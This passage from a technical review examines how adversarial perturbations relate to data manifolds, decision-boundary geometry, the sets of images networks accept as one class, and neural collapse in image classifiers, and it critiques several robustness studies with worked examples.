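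According to the off-manifold explanation, adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to changes that move an image off the manifold. An attacker then gains more by moving the image along the manifold, towards images of another class, and such a change looks like part of an object. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, robust training similarly turned the gradient from the narrow coordinate x₂ towards x₁.

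Those data fill the whole plane, so they have no manifold. A mismatch between the attacker's norm and the variance of the data is therefore enough to change the gradient's direction, and aligned gradients alone do not show that the earlier attacks left a manifold. Resemblance to a class is also judged by eye, and a perturbation can contain recognisable patterns while most of its length lies in other directions.

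### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues explain these appearances by how the decision boundary forms during training. In their model, natural images lie on a thin horizontal sheet in a space with many more dimensions, and training has two phases. In a fast clinging phase, the boundary moves close to the sheet almost everywhere. In a slower dimpling phase, it bends slightly below the images of one class and slightly above those of the other. The network's gradients are steep at right angles to the sheet, so shallow dimples can separate the classes and a tiny step in that direction can cross the boundary.

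In this picture, an attack that makes a network label a cat as "guacamole" moves the image at right angles to the sheet of natural images, rather than towards images of guacamole. It ends in a region that contains no natural images but that the network also labels "guacamole". A random direction at right angles to the sheet looks like noise because its entries are small and of both signs, about 0.018 in size for a unit vector in 3,072 dimensions. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which lengthens the perpendicular route and gives the best attack a larger component along the sheet. Shamir and colleagues propose that this is why attacks on robust networks partly resemble the target class.

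The model is compatible with the small share of perturbations in the top principal components, but it needs a further assumption to explain the peak in the middle ones. The middle components hold 29% of the image variance, so images do vary along them. They can still contain the vertical directions if the sheet is strongly curved, just as the plane of the circle contains the direction towards its centre. Mouton suggests that the dimples may lie there. Principal components cannot confirm or rule this out, because they describe the whole dataset, while the vertical direction changes from image to image. The short-range correlations that Roth and colleagues measured show that perturbations are not simply random noise at right angles to the sheet.

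The relabelling experiment of Ilyas et al. has a different explanation under this model. Suppose the original boundary runs ε below each cat and ε above each guacamole. An attack lowers the cats by 2ε and raises the guacamoles by 2ε, and a new network trains on the altered images with the two labels swapped. To fit those labels, its boundary has to pass between the old and new positions of each image, close to the original boundary. Unaltered cats therefore still lie on the "cat" side.

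On this account, the vertical shift does not need to be present in ordinary photographs. It only determines on which side of the sheet the new network puts its boundary. For Ilyas and colleagues, the perturbation contains a pattern that predicts the class of ordinary photographs. Shamir and colleagues say that the explanations do not necessarily conflict. The shifts in Haldar's theorem show how both could hold, since they are off-manifold and predict the label. Telling the accounts apart would require measuring whether the small off-manifold components of clean images predict their class.

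Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network, but a new network trained on images perturbed this way learned nothing about ordinary photographs. This is a difficulty for the purely geometric account, which would have to explain why a new network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from perturbations that cross the boundary in one direction but not from those that cross it in another.

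Some of the evidence for the two phases comes from small synthetic examples. Shamir and colleagues trained networks on a line in a plane and on a plane in three dimensions, and the boundary first approached the data and then bent around the labels. These manifolds are flat and have no cluster shifts. Haldar and colleagues predict that the off-manifold weights vanish in such cases if training runs to convergence. Real training stops earlier, so both the observation and the prediction can be right, but the steep vertical gradients would then depend on the starting weights and the length of training. In Haldar and colleagues' simulations, which included cluster shifts, smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights improved robustness only slightly.

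## The set of images a network accepts as one class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. They argue that adversarial examples exist because this set has so many dimensions that every image lies close to it.

### Defining and sampling the set

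Salvatore and colleagues call this set the network's perceptual manifold for a class c:

PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. Any input that passes the threshold belongs to the set, whether or not it looks like a photograph. They draw samples from it by gradient ascent:

1. Start from a noise image in which every value is random and uniform between 0 and 1.
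2. Change the image in the direction that raises log p(c | x).
3. Return any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability exceeds 0.9, then stop.

Two measures estimate the dimension of the cloud of points formed by about a million samples. One is the participation ratio of the samples' centred covariance, computed separately for each class. The other, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d). In 20 dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds 1.1 for about 15% of samples, and in 500 dimensions it does so for almost none. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so the estimates for networks are only lower bounds.

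### Thousands of dimensions against ten or twenty

The participation ratios for networks with standard training are close to the number of pixel values, while those for photographs of a single class are tiny:

| Network | Pixel values | Accepted images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
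| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

The nearest-neighbour estimates differ less, but in the same direction. They are at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 20 for photographs.

The CLIP model maps images and texts into a shared space, where the cosine between an image and a text measures how well they match. For CLIP, the set contains every image whose cosine with a given prompt is at least 0.6. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues used the nonsense prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its set had about the same dimension as those for meaningful prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension depends very little on what the prompt means. The samples looked like noise for every prompt. These results could mean that CLIP accepts vast numbers of meaningless images, or that the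 measurement mainly reflects the noise from which the search starts.

The 0.6 threshold also excludes ordinary photographs, which score only about 0.3 when matched with a simple prompt. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of 60% to 70%, so most photographs of cats also lie outside such a network's set for "cat".

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But they did not measure the volume, and the participation ratio does not determine it. A cube with sides half as long as those of the full cube of possible images has the same participation ratio, 3,072, but only 1/2^3072 of the volume.

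The comparison with people is also uneven, because a collection of cat photographs contains only some of the images that people would accept as a cat. People would also accept a small cat surrounded by random noise, and a collection with many such images would have a much higher participation ratio. Strictly, the set people accept and the set a network accepts both have all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction leaves a confidently classified image confidently classified.

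### The distance from a random point to an ellipsoid

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the accepted set with a filled ellipsoid that has d dimensions and lies in the D-dimensional space of images. Its centre is a random point in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

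where R, the effective radius, is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's principal radii. Each coordinate of two random points differs by 1/6 on average when squared. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so the point cannot get any closer to it there, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance.

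In a simulation with D = 3,072, the radii were drawn uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. With 20 dimensions, the second term is zero and the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509. The squared distance between two random points is only slightly larger, at 512.

At full dimension, only the second term remains, and the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², about 11, while the paper's figure is about 50. Solving for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with these radii gives about 52, so the paper's figure is right for the ellipsoid. The formula is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, which ignores how close the surface is to the centre along the short axes.

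Whether a high-dimensional set comes close to every point also depends on its size. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 lies at a squared distance of (22.6 − 1)², or about 468, almost as far as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Even a squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, four times the length of the largest perturbation allowed by the usual max-norm limit of 8/255. The ellipsoid shows that adding dimensions can bring a large set closer, but its distances are still much larger than those at which attacks succeed.

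### Eighteen networks compared

Salvatore and colleagues then predicted that the accepted sets of more robust networks would have fewer dimensions and lie further from random images. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%.

Both predictions held. Averaged over the ten classes, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from the starting noise to the accepted image rose from near zero to about 600. The paper describes these correlations as clear and strong but gives no coefficients. On ImageNet, with nine classes and a threshold of 0.8, more robust networks again had lower ratios and larger distances.

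Individual classes differ widely, as four of the CIFAR-10 networks show:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of accepted images | Appearance of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | noise |
| 43.2% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | noise |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | recognisable for these classes |
| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | recognisable for these classes |

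The second network withstands attacks on 43% of test images, although the ratio for its "frog" set is nearly as high as for a network with no robustness. A network can therefore gain considerable robustness while its ratio remains far above that of photographs. This is compatible with the overall trend, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that dimension is the main limit on robustness.

A classifier does not always need to accept a low-dimensional set of inputs to be robust. In the two-dimensional Gaussian problem, the classifiers with weights (1, 20) and (1, 1.17) both accept a half-plane as class +1. Both half-planes are two-dimensional, but the first classifier is 49.9% accurate under attack and the second is 80.1% accurate.

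Salvatore and colleagues take the recognisable dogs and horses as a sign that human and machine perception begin to agree once the dimension of the accepted set is low enough. Another possible explanation for these images is that robust networks tend to have perceptually aligned gradients, a pattern that *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also found in attacks that reconstruct training data by optimising an input. Gradient ascent from noise adds up many such gradients, so it could produce a recognisable dog whatever the set's dimension.

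### The covariance spectra of accepted images

The eigenvalues of the covariance show how the shape of the set of accepted images differs between networks. Photographs of trucks have a broad spectrum that includes eigenvalues below one millionth, so they hardly vary in many directions. For images the standard network accepts as trucks, the eigenvalues form a single narrow peak near 0.1, so these images vary about equally in every direction. The spectrum is broader for more robust networks, but even the most robust ones do not reproduce the long tail of tiny eigenvalues found in photographs.

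Greater robustness therefore goes with more collapsed directions in the covariance of the input images that a network accepts as one class. Most of these images are not photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did not measure the covariance of the representations, which can behave very differently. Under neural collapse, for example, photographs that vary widely have nearly identical representations.

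The accepted set can be narrow along a direction without the network being vulnerable along it. Moving an image far enough in that direction lowers the network's confidence in the class, but another class may not overtake it within the perturbation budget.

To compare directions, Salvatore and colleagues took the eigenvectors that explain 90% of the variance in photographs and an equal number of leading eigenvectors of the accepted images. They averaged the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces, which gives a score of 1 if the subspaces coincide. The score was at chance level for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones. Including more eigenvectors of the accepted images raised the score at about the rate expected for random directions.

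A score at chance level provides little information about standard networks, because their eigenvalues are all nearly equal and random fluctuations in the sample determine which eigenvectors come first. The result is more informative for robust networks, whose spectra are broad. The images they accept vary more in some directions than in others, but those directions are mostly not the main ones in which photographs vary.

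The samples' spatial frequencies improve more with robustness. Samples from standard networks have equal power at all frequencies, like white noise. In photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, and samples from more robust networks come closer to this pattern but don't match it.

### How much the starting noise determines the result

A value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. Before the search begins, the covariance of the noise images is therefore 1/12 times the identity matrix, and its true participation ratio is 3,072. With a million samples, the finite-sample formula of Chun and colleagues gives a measured ratio of about 3,063, and random fluctuations spread the eigenvalues between about 0.074 and 0.093. These are close to the standard network's ratio of about 3,060 and its narrow eigenvalue peak near 0.1. For images with 150,528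 values, the same formula gives a ratio of about 130,800, close to the ImageNet result.

The match occurs because the search stops as soon as it crosses the threshold. In a standard network, a very small change is enough to cross it, so the samples are still almost the original noise. Their covariance describes the starting points and gives little information about how far the accepted set extends beyond them.

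This also affects the comparison between networks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the search always changes images along the same ten directions, equally in each and independently of the starting noise. Only the average squared length T of the change differs between networks. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the participation ratio is then

(256 + T)² / (21.3 + T/6 + T²/10),

where 256 is the total variance of the noise.

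| Average squared length of the change | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,068 |
| 10 | 2,144 |
| 100 | 122 |
| 600 | 20 |

The ratio falls from nearly 3,072 to 20 although the directions never change. A robust network responds less to small changes, so the search usually has to move further to reach the threshold. This alone could lower the participation ratio and increase the distance, even if dimension had no effect on robustness. The fixed threshold of 0.9 adds to the problem because it is well above robust networks' confidence on real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also sometimes had to change the optimiser or add noise or momentum to complete the search, mostly for the more robust networks.

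The changes themselves are still informative. In this simple model with T = 600, a ratio of 250 would require the changes to spread over about 130 directions. Measuring their covariance separately would show whether robust networks confine them to fewer directions.

As a control for the distances, Salvatore and colleagues also started the search from photographs of other classes and measured how far it had to go to reach the "truck" set. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and correlated strongly with them across networks, so the distance result does not depend on starting from noise. But the researchers did not recompute the dimension from these starting points. For a standard network, the search would barely change the photographs, so their participation ratio should stay around 10. Single-coloured starting images, which have only three degrees of freedom, should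 give a ratio of about 3. The estimated dimension of the same network's set would then be 3, 10 or 3,060, depending on the starting images.

To test the hypothesis properly, one would have to explore the accepted set after reaching it, for example with a long random walk inside it, and check that different starting points lead to the same covariance.

### Evidence from photographs

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, estimated the dimension of accepted sets by another method. The method starts from a training image of a different class and searches a random subspace through that image for one that the network assigns to the target class. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so the fewer dimensions the search needs, the more the accepted set must have.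 For CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, the estimate was more than 3,000 of 3,072 dimensions, regardless of the starting images.

This estimate is better evidence for a high dimension than the participation ratio, because it doesn't simply copy the covariance of the starting points. But for a curved set, the effective dimension depends on how wide an angle the set covers as seen from the starting image, so it can be high because the set is large or close to that image.

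The relation to robustness was also the reverse of the later finding. Among WideResNets trained with data augmentation, those with higher-dimensional sets were more accurate on images with random noise, blur and other corruptions. Resistance to such corruptions differs from resistance to attacks, so the studies do not directly contradict each other, but they show that not every kind of robustness goes with fewer dimensions.

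Fort and colleagues also report a participation ratio of about 260 for photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, which would remove the gap between photographs and the most robust networks. But the same paper reports that about 98 principal components explain 90% of the variance, in which case the participation ratio cannot exceed 98/0.9², or about 121. The later figure of about 10 is below this limit.

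Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted class, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each added direction. The boundary was usually also close along random mixtures of these directions, so the adversarial region is more than a few isolated spikes. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter.

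These measurements support the more modest part of the argument, that photographs lie close to other classes in many directions and that adversarial training increases the distance. They do not show that the set of images accepted as one class fills almost the whole space, because they cover only 50 of 3,072 directions and count any change of class, even when the network has low confidence in the new class.

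## Class clusters in the last hidden layer under attack

Under neural collapse, the representations of each class form a tight cluster. The wide gaps between clusters might protect a network from small perturbations, but having features that hardly vary within a class might also make it easy to attack. Covariance here means the covariance of the representations, mostly within classes and on training images.

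### The four parts of neural collapse

Let h_{i,c} be the representation of image i in class c, μ_c the mean of that class, μ_G the mean of all images and C the number of classes. Papyan and colleagues described four tendencies in networks that keep training after they classify every training image correctly:

- **Variability collapse (NC1).** Each representation approaches its class mean: h_{i,c} → μ_c.
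- **Equal lengths and angles (NC2).** The centred means μ_c − μ_G approach the same length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- **Self-duality (NC3).** The readout weights of each class point in the same direction as its centred mean: w_c/‖w_c‖ → (μ_c − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖.
- **Nearest-mean classification (NC4).** The class with the highest score, w_c·h + b_c, becomes the class whose mean is nearest to h.

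With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the angle between any two centred means is 96.4 degrees (cosine −1/9), the largest angle that can separate every pair among ten vectors.

The usual measure of variability collapse is

tr(Σ_B† Σ_W),

where † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it is not zero. The measure falls to zero as the clusters tighten. In the earlier example, with class means at (5, 0) and (−5, 0) and within-class variances of 0.01 and 1, the measure is 0.01/25 = 0.0004. The second axis does not count, despite its larger variance, because the class means do not differ along it. The means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions, so in a layer with 512 units the measure ignores variation in the other 503. A value near zero therefore means that the classes are tight compared with the distances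 between them, not that the features have stopped varying altogether.

Under complete collapse, the total covariance of the clean training representations has C − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. The readout weights lie in the same C − 1 dimensions, so movement in any other direction leaves the scores unchanged. An attack that changes the predicted class must therefore move the representation along the directions of greatest total variance. Within-class variance, however, is almost zero in every direction. By that measure, every possible shift follows a "collapsed" direction, so finding that an attack does so doesn't distinguish it from any other shift.

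### From one cluster to another

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how attacks affect these clusters. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and an 18-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, long enough for the clusters to form. They then attacked the training images with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, under a max-norm budget of 8/255.

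The control was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, added to every pixel value. This noise typically has a Euclidean length of 1.74, the maximum for the attack, so it is typically at least as long as the attack's perturbation.

On clean training images, the measures of collapse converged as expected, and the noise barely changed them. The attack lowered accuracy to 0%, and the clusters disappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their correct labels. Attacks with smaller budgets disturbed the clusters less. The difference between the effects of noise and the attack fits the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

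The clusters partly reappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the class that the network predicted. For example, the mean of the images wrongly classified as cats pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the clean cats. They call this movement to another class's cluster "cluster leaping". They treat 0.2 radians (11.4 degrees) as a small angle, compared with 96.4 degrees between classes. However, the new means varied in length, so the regular arrangement did not return.

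An untargeted attack did not have to end this way, since it only tries to raise the loss for the correct class. If it moved a representation straight away from its own class mean and past the centre, the representation would end up 83.6 degrees from each of the other nine means. The gradient of the loss helps explain why this does not happen. With respect to the representation, it is

p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … − w_c,

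where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. Once one wrong class has most of the probability, the gradient is close to w_k − w_c, which under self-duality points from the correct class mean to the wrong one. Further PGD steps then push the representation towards that cluster.

In a second experiment, Su and colleagues used targeted attacks to move every class to the next one in the list, and all of the attacks succeeded. The class means of the attacked images kept nearly equal angles and lay close in direction to the clean means of the target classes. Their lengths again differed, and the images were more spread out around them. The choice of labels cannot explain the extra spread here, because each class moves as a whole and the correct and target labels therefore define the same groups. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

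### The same clusters with different robustness

An invented example shows why tight clusters do not prevent such jumps. Each input has two values, a and b. In one class a = 1 and b = 0.01, and in the other a = −1 and b = −0.01. One network computes h = a, and another computes h = 100b and limits the result to between −1 and 1.

Both networks place every clean input at exactly 1 or −1, so they score the same on every measure of neural collapse. With a max-norm budget of 0.03, an attacker can move the first network's representation only from 1 to 0.97. With the same budget, the attacker can lower b from 0.01 to −0.02, which moves the second network's representation from 1 to −1, the exact mean of the other class.

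The two networks differ in their Jacobians, which measure how fast the representation changes as the input moves away from a training image. Robustness depends on this rate, but neural collapse only describes where a network maps the training images themselves. The second network is vulnerable because it amplifies a non-robust feature, and its clusters would be just as tight if it used the robust one.

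### Attacked images in the early layers

In the standard networks, clean images form tighter clusters from one layer to the next. Su and colleagues found that attacked images cluster about as tightly as clean ones in the early layers, but not in the later ones. They then built a classifier that uses an early layer's features to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean. It classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly, on both training and test data, although the full network got none of the attacked training images right.

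Su and colleagues computed the perturbations against the full network, so the 40% figure does not mean that the early layers are robust to every attack within the budget. An attacker who targeted the nearest-mean classifier directly might find more effective perturbations. Su and colleagues also caution against comparing this figure with the lower one for early layers of adversarially trained networks, since each network faced perturbations designed against it.

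The result seems to conflict with that of Altinisik and colleagues, who found that attacked images were furthest off the data manifold in the early layers of vision networks, but the two measurements cover different parts of the shift. A representation can move in directions that clean images rarely use and still be closest to its own class mean. Much of the shift in the early layers could be of this harmless kind, and later layers could then turn it into movement between classes.

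### Adversarial training and TRADES

Su and colleagues next trained the same two architectures adversarially until they classified every training image correctly, with and without an attack. Clean and attacked images both collapsed into clusters, though the attacked ones did so less tightly. By the end of training, the clean and attacked means of each class pointed in almost the same direction. The angle between them had grown for a while early in training, which Su and colleagues attribute to clean clusters forming before the network could resist attacks.

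TRADES gave a different result. Its loss is

L(clean image, correct label) + β · KL(clean output, attacked output),

where L is the usual classification loss and KL measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. Su and colleagues set β to 6. Training reduced both terms to nearly zero, so the network fitted the training images about as well as under adversarial training. Yet its representations did not collapse. The measures of collapse stayed roughly ten times higher than after adversarial training, for clean and attacked images alike, and the class means did not approach equal angles.

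| Training | Clean training images | Attacked training images | Resists attacks on training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | collapsed | clusters lost | no |
| Adversarial | collapsed | collapsed, less tightly | yes |
| TRADES | not collapsed | not collapsed | yes |

Standard training produces strong collapse but no robustness, contrary to Papyan and colleagues' suggestion that collapse helps a network withstand attacks. Collapse does not prevent robustness, since adversarially trained networks have both. The TRADES networks show that robustness does not require collapse.

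A weaker link is still possible, because the three methods differ in much more than how tightly they cluster the training images. We cannot tell from comparing them what would happen if only the degree of collapse changed. Experiments on networks that researchers compress on purpose come closer to isolating that effect.

The clusters also fit training images much better than new ones. Even with standard training, test images do not collapse in the same way, and the difference was larger with robust training. Su and colleagues report that their robust networks classified fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, although adversarial training reached 100% on attacked training images. When clean and attacked training images form matching clusters, the match therefore partly reflects memorisation of those images and is a poor guide to the network's robustness on others.

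### A perturbation that gathers features

In other experiments, attacks made representations more alike. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) studied universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same δ to every image. Their method uses no labels and finds a δ that minimizes the average cosine between h(x) and h(x + δ) over many images. They attacked six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and several vision transformers, with a max-norm budget of 10/255.

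The perturbation changed the predicted class of 91.5% to 98.5% of images across the convolutional networks. Most of the new predictions fell into very few classes. A 16-layer VGG classified 93.3% of all perturbed images as "brain coral", one of 1,000 classes, and gave the perturbation alone the same label. The effect was weaker in AlexNet, an older network, where the most common class accounted for 35.2% of predictions. A perturbation computed from 1,000 images, one per class, was almost as effective as one computed from 50,000.

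Ye and colleagues also found that tr(Σ_WΣ_B†) fell after the attack. They conclude that the perturbation gathers the representations in a new direction and makes the collapse more severe. In their view, neural collapse also explains why universal perturbations exist, because images with similar representations should respond to the same change.

The second argument does not follow from collapse alone. Even if two images have the same representation, the same perturbation can change their representations differently, because the Jacobian depends on the image. Ye and colleagues also did not compare networks with different degrees of collapse. Their results do show that the layer before the readout is an effective place to attack.

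The fall in the measure depends partly on the labels, because Ye and colleagues grouped perturbed images by predicted class. A linear readout gives the same label to representations that lie in the same region, so this grouping favours compact clusters. A dominant label is also a problem. If 93.3% of 50,000 images receive one label, only about 3,300 remain for the other 999 classes, or about three each, and a class with a single image has no within-class variance.

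The choice of labels can greatly change the measure. Suppose three collapsed classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and an attack sends half of each class to each of the other two corners. If we group the attacked points by predicted class, the measure is 0, as it was before the attack. If we group them by correct class, the measure rises to 6 because each group is split between two corners. For the same reason, Su and colleagues saw the clusters disappear with correct labels and partly return with predicted ones.

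Labels do not explain the whole difference between the two studies. When Su and colleagues gave each image its own perturbation, the attacked images were more scattered around the new class means than clean images were, even when the labels matched the targets. The universal attack perturbs every image with the same pattern, and when that pattern is strong enough to dominate the representation, the representations differ less from image to image. Predictions under the universal attack concentrate in one class, which supports this explanation without relying on the measure of collapse.

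### Variance that falls as the attack proceeds

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, found a loss of variance without using universal perturbations. They attacked an 18-layer network, trained with a variant of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 images using 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. In a convolutional network, each channel produces a grid of responses to an image. Wang and colleagues took the mean and standard deviation of these responses for each image and examined how the two statistics varied across images.

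The distribution of channel means kept almost the same centre during the attack but narrowed as the number of steps grew. The standard deviations of the responses shrank on average and differed less between images. Wang and colleagues infer that attacked images are harder for the network to tell apart.

In their theoretical argument, Wang and colleagues treat each attacked example as a weighted average of clean ones. Averaging tends to pull values together, and repeated averaging would eventually make all examples identical. The argument assumes that the attacked examples stay within the convex hull of the clean ones, the region that such averages can reach, and that the overall mean does not change. The variance can still rise under these assumptions, so they claim only that a decrease is highly probable. For example, clean values of −1, 0, 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.5. If an attack moves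 the two zeros to −0.9 and 0.9, the range and mean stay the same, but the variance rises to about 0.9.

The proof also reduces each example to one number, the average of its features. This average is the coordinate along one direction, which weights every feature equally, so variance could fall in that direction while growing in the directions that separate the classes.

Wang and colleagues used their finding to build a defence that adds random noise to each channel's mean and standard deviation, in proportion to how much these statistics vary across the current batch of images. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised one robust network's accuracy from 0.5% to 83.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small Euclidean perturbation. Another network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.8% before they fine-tuned it with the method and between 45.4% and 47.1% afterwards,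 depending on the settings.

If lost variance were the main cause of the errors, restoring it should have helped against both attacks. But the noise increases variance regardless of class, so it does not restore the differences the attack removed. Random noise can also interfere with an attack's search for a perturbation, which may explain much of the gain against Carlini–Wagner. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result under AutoAttack to its targeted component, since the channel statistics discard information about direction.

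The variance that Wang and colleagues measured is total variance across all images, whereas the measures of Su and colleagues concern variance within classes. One can fall while the other rises. Suppose two equally large, fully collapsed classes lie at 5 and −5 on a line:

| Effect of the attack | Within-class variance, correct labels | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 |
| Every image moves to the other cluster | 0 | 25 |
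| Half of each class moves 4 units towards the other | 4 | 13 |
| Every image moves to the cluster at 5 | 0 | 0 |

The third row resembles an adversarially trained network, where attacks push representations partway towards another class. Each class spreads out, as Su and colleagues found, while the data as a whole contract, as Wang and colleagues found. In standard networks, attacked representations typically jump all the way to another cluster, which need not change the total variance. The last row is an extreme form of the universal attack. Whether attacks expand or shrink the feature covariance therefore depends on the attack, the training method and the labels used.

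### How far the representation moves

Changes in covariance do not show how far individual images have moved. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compared each attacked image with its clean version in 48 small networks. Each network had two hidden layers and trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks had standard training, and the other 45 trained against one of three attacks at one of five budgets. The study uses three measures:

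- **Normalised displacement** is the average distance between the clean and attacked representations of an image, divided by the median distance between two clean representations.
- **Neighbour recovery** is the share of attacked representations that have their own clean version among the ten nearest clean representations.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy** compares the two clouds of points as wholes, without matching individual images.

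The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(clean, clean) + average k(attacked, attacked) − 2 × average k(clean, attacked),

where k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²) is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant γ sets the scale of distance. Two identical clouds have a discrepancy of zero.

The measures can give very different results for the same attack. Suppose ten classes of equal size have collapsed completely, and an attack moves each cluster exactly onto the next. Displacement is 1, because images move as far as the typical distance between two images, and neighbour recovery is 0. But the discrepancy is also 0, because the cloud as a whole is unchanged. The discrepancy alone would therefore show no effect from an attack that fooled the network on every image.

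All three training attacks take a single step along the gradient g and differ only in how they scale it. The first is the fast gradient sign method. The second scales the gradient to a Euclidean length of ε. The third divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies it by ε, so only the most sensitive pixel changes by the full amount. At the second-highest budget, where ε is 16/255 for the first and third attacks and 1 for the second, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

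| Trained against | Sign attack | Euclidean attack | Largest-entry attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| Sign attack | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| Euclidean attack | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| Largest-entry attack | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

When each defended network faced only the attack it was trained against, the networks trained on the largest-entry attack lost the least accuracy, 8.9 points. But averaged over the three attacks, they did worst of the defended networks on the geometric measures, with the largest displacement (0.153) and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.55). The networks trained on the sign attack had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that the same defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and geometry.

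Most of this conflict comes from the unequal strength of the attacks. At this budget, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation was 1.33 for the sign attack, 0.76 for the Euclidean attack and 0.32 for the largest-entry attack. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some matched tests harder than others. When all networks face the same attack, as in each column of the table, those trained on the largest-entry attack are the least accurate of the defended networks. Training on this attack is therefore the weakest defence by both accuracy and geometry.

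A defence can reduce the displacement of representations and the loss of accuracy by different amounts. At the highest budget, the sign attack lowered the accuracy of undefended networks by 85.6 points and displaced their representations by 0.414. Training on the largest-entry attack reduced the displacement by 28%, to 0.300, but reduced the loss of accuracy by only 16%, to 72.1 points. Training on the sign attack reduced the displacement by half and the loss of accuracy by 62%. The reductions can differ because even a smaller shift can move a representation across the decision boundary.

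The reported distances also depend on an embedding. Ismalej and colleagues first reduced the 64 activations of the last hidden layer to three coordinates with M-PHATE, which builds a graph of neighbouring points and links each clean image to its attacked version. For undefended networks under the sign attack at the second-highest budget, neighbour recovery was 0.247 in these three dimensions but 0.874 in the original 64. Most attacked images therefore stayed close to their clean versions in the network's own representation, and the low recovery in three dimensions comes largely from the embedding.

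Results from single-step attacks on small MNIST networks are also weak evidence about PGD on larger ones, where repeated steps can move a representation into another cluster. None of the three measures records the direction of the shift, so movement that leaves the class scores unchanged adds as much to displacement as movement straight across the decision boundary. Testing whether attacks favour collapsed directions requires projecting the shifts onto the eigenvectors of the feature covariance.

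## Removing weak directions from the feature covariance

If attacks work mainly through collapsed directions of the representation, deleting those directions should make a network harder to fool. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) tried this on trained networks in *Robust Feature Inference*, changing only the readout weights. The covariance here is the total, uncentred covariance of clean training representations in the last hidden layer, Σ = E[h(x)h(x)ᵀ].

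### A lower bound on robustness

Singh and colleagues treat classification as regression. Each class c has a numerical target y_c, which the network estimates as w_c·h(x). A feature is a linear map of the representation, f(x) = Mh(x), and its robustness for class c is

E[ inf y_c (w_c·f(x + δ)) ],

the average agreement between target and estimate after the worst perturbation within a Euclidean budget ε.

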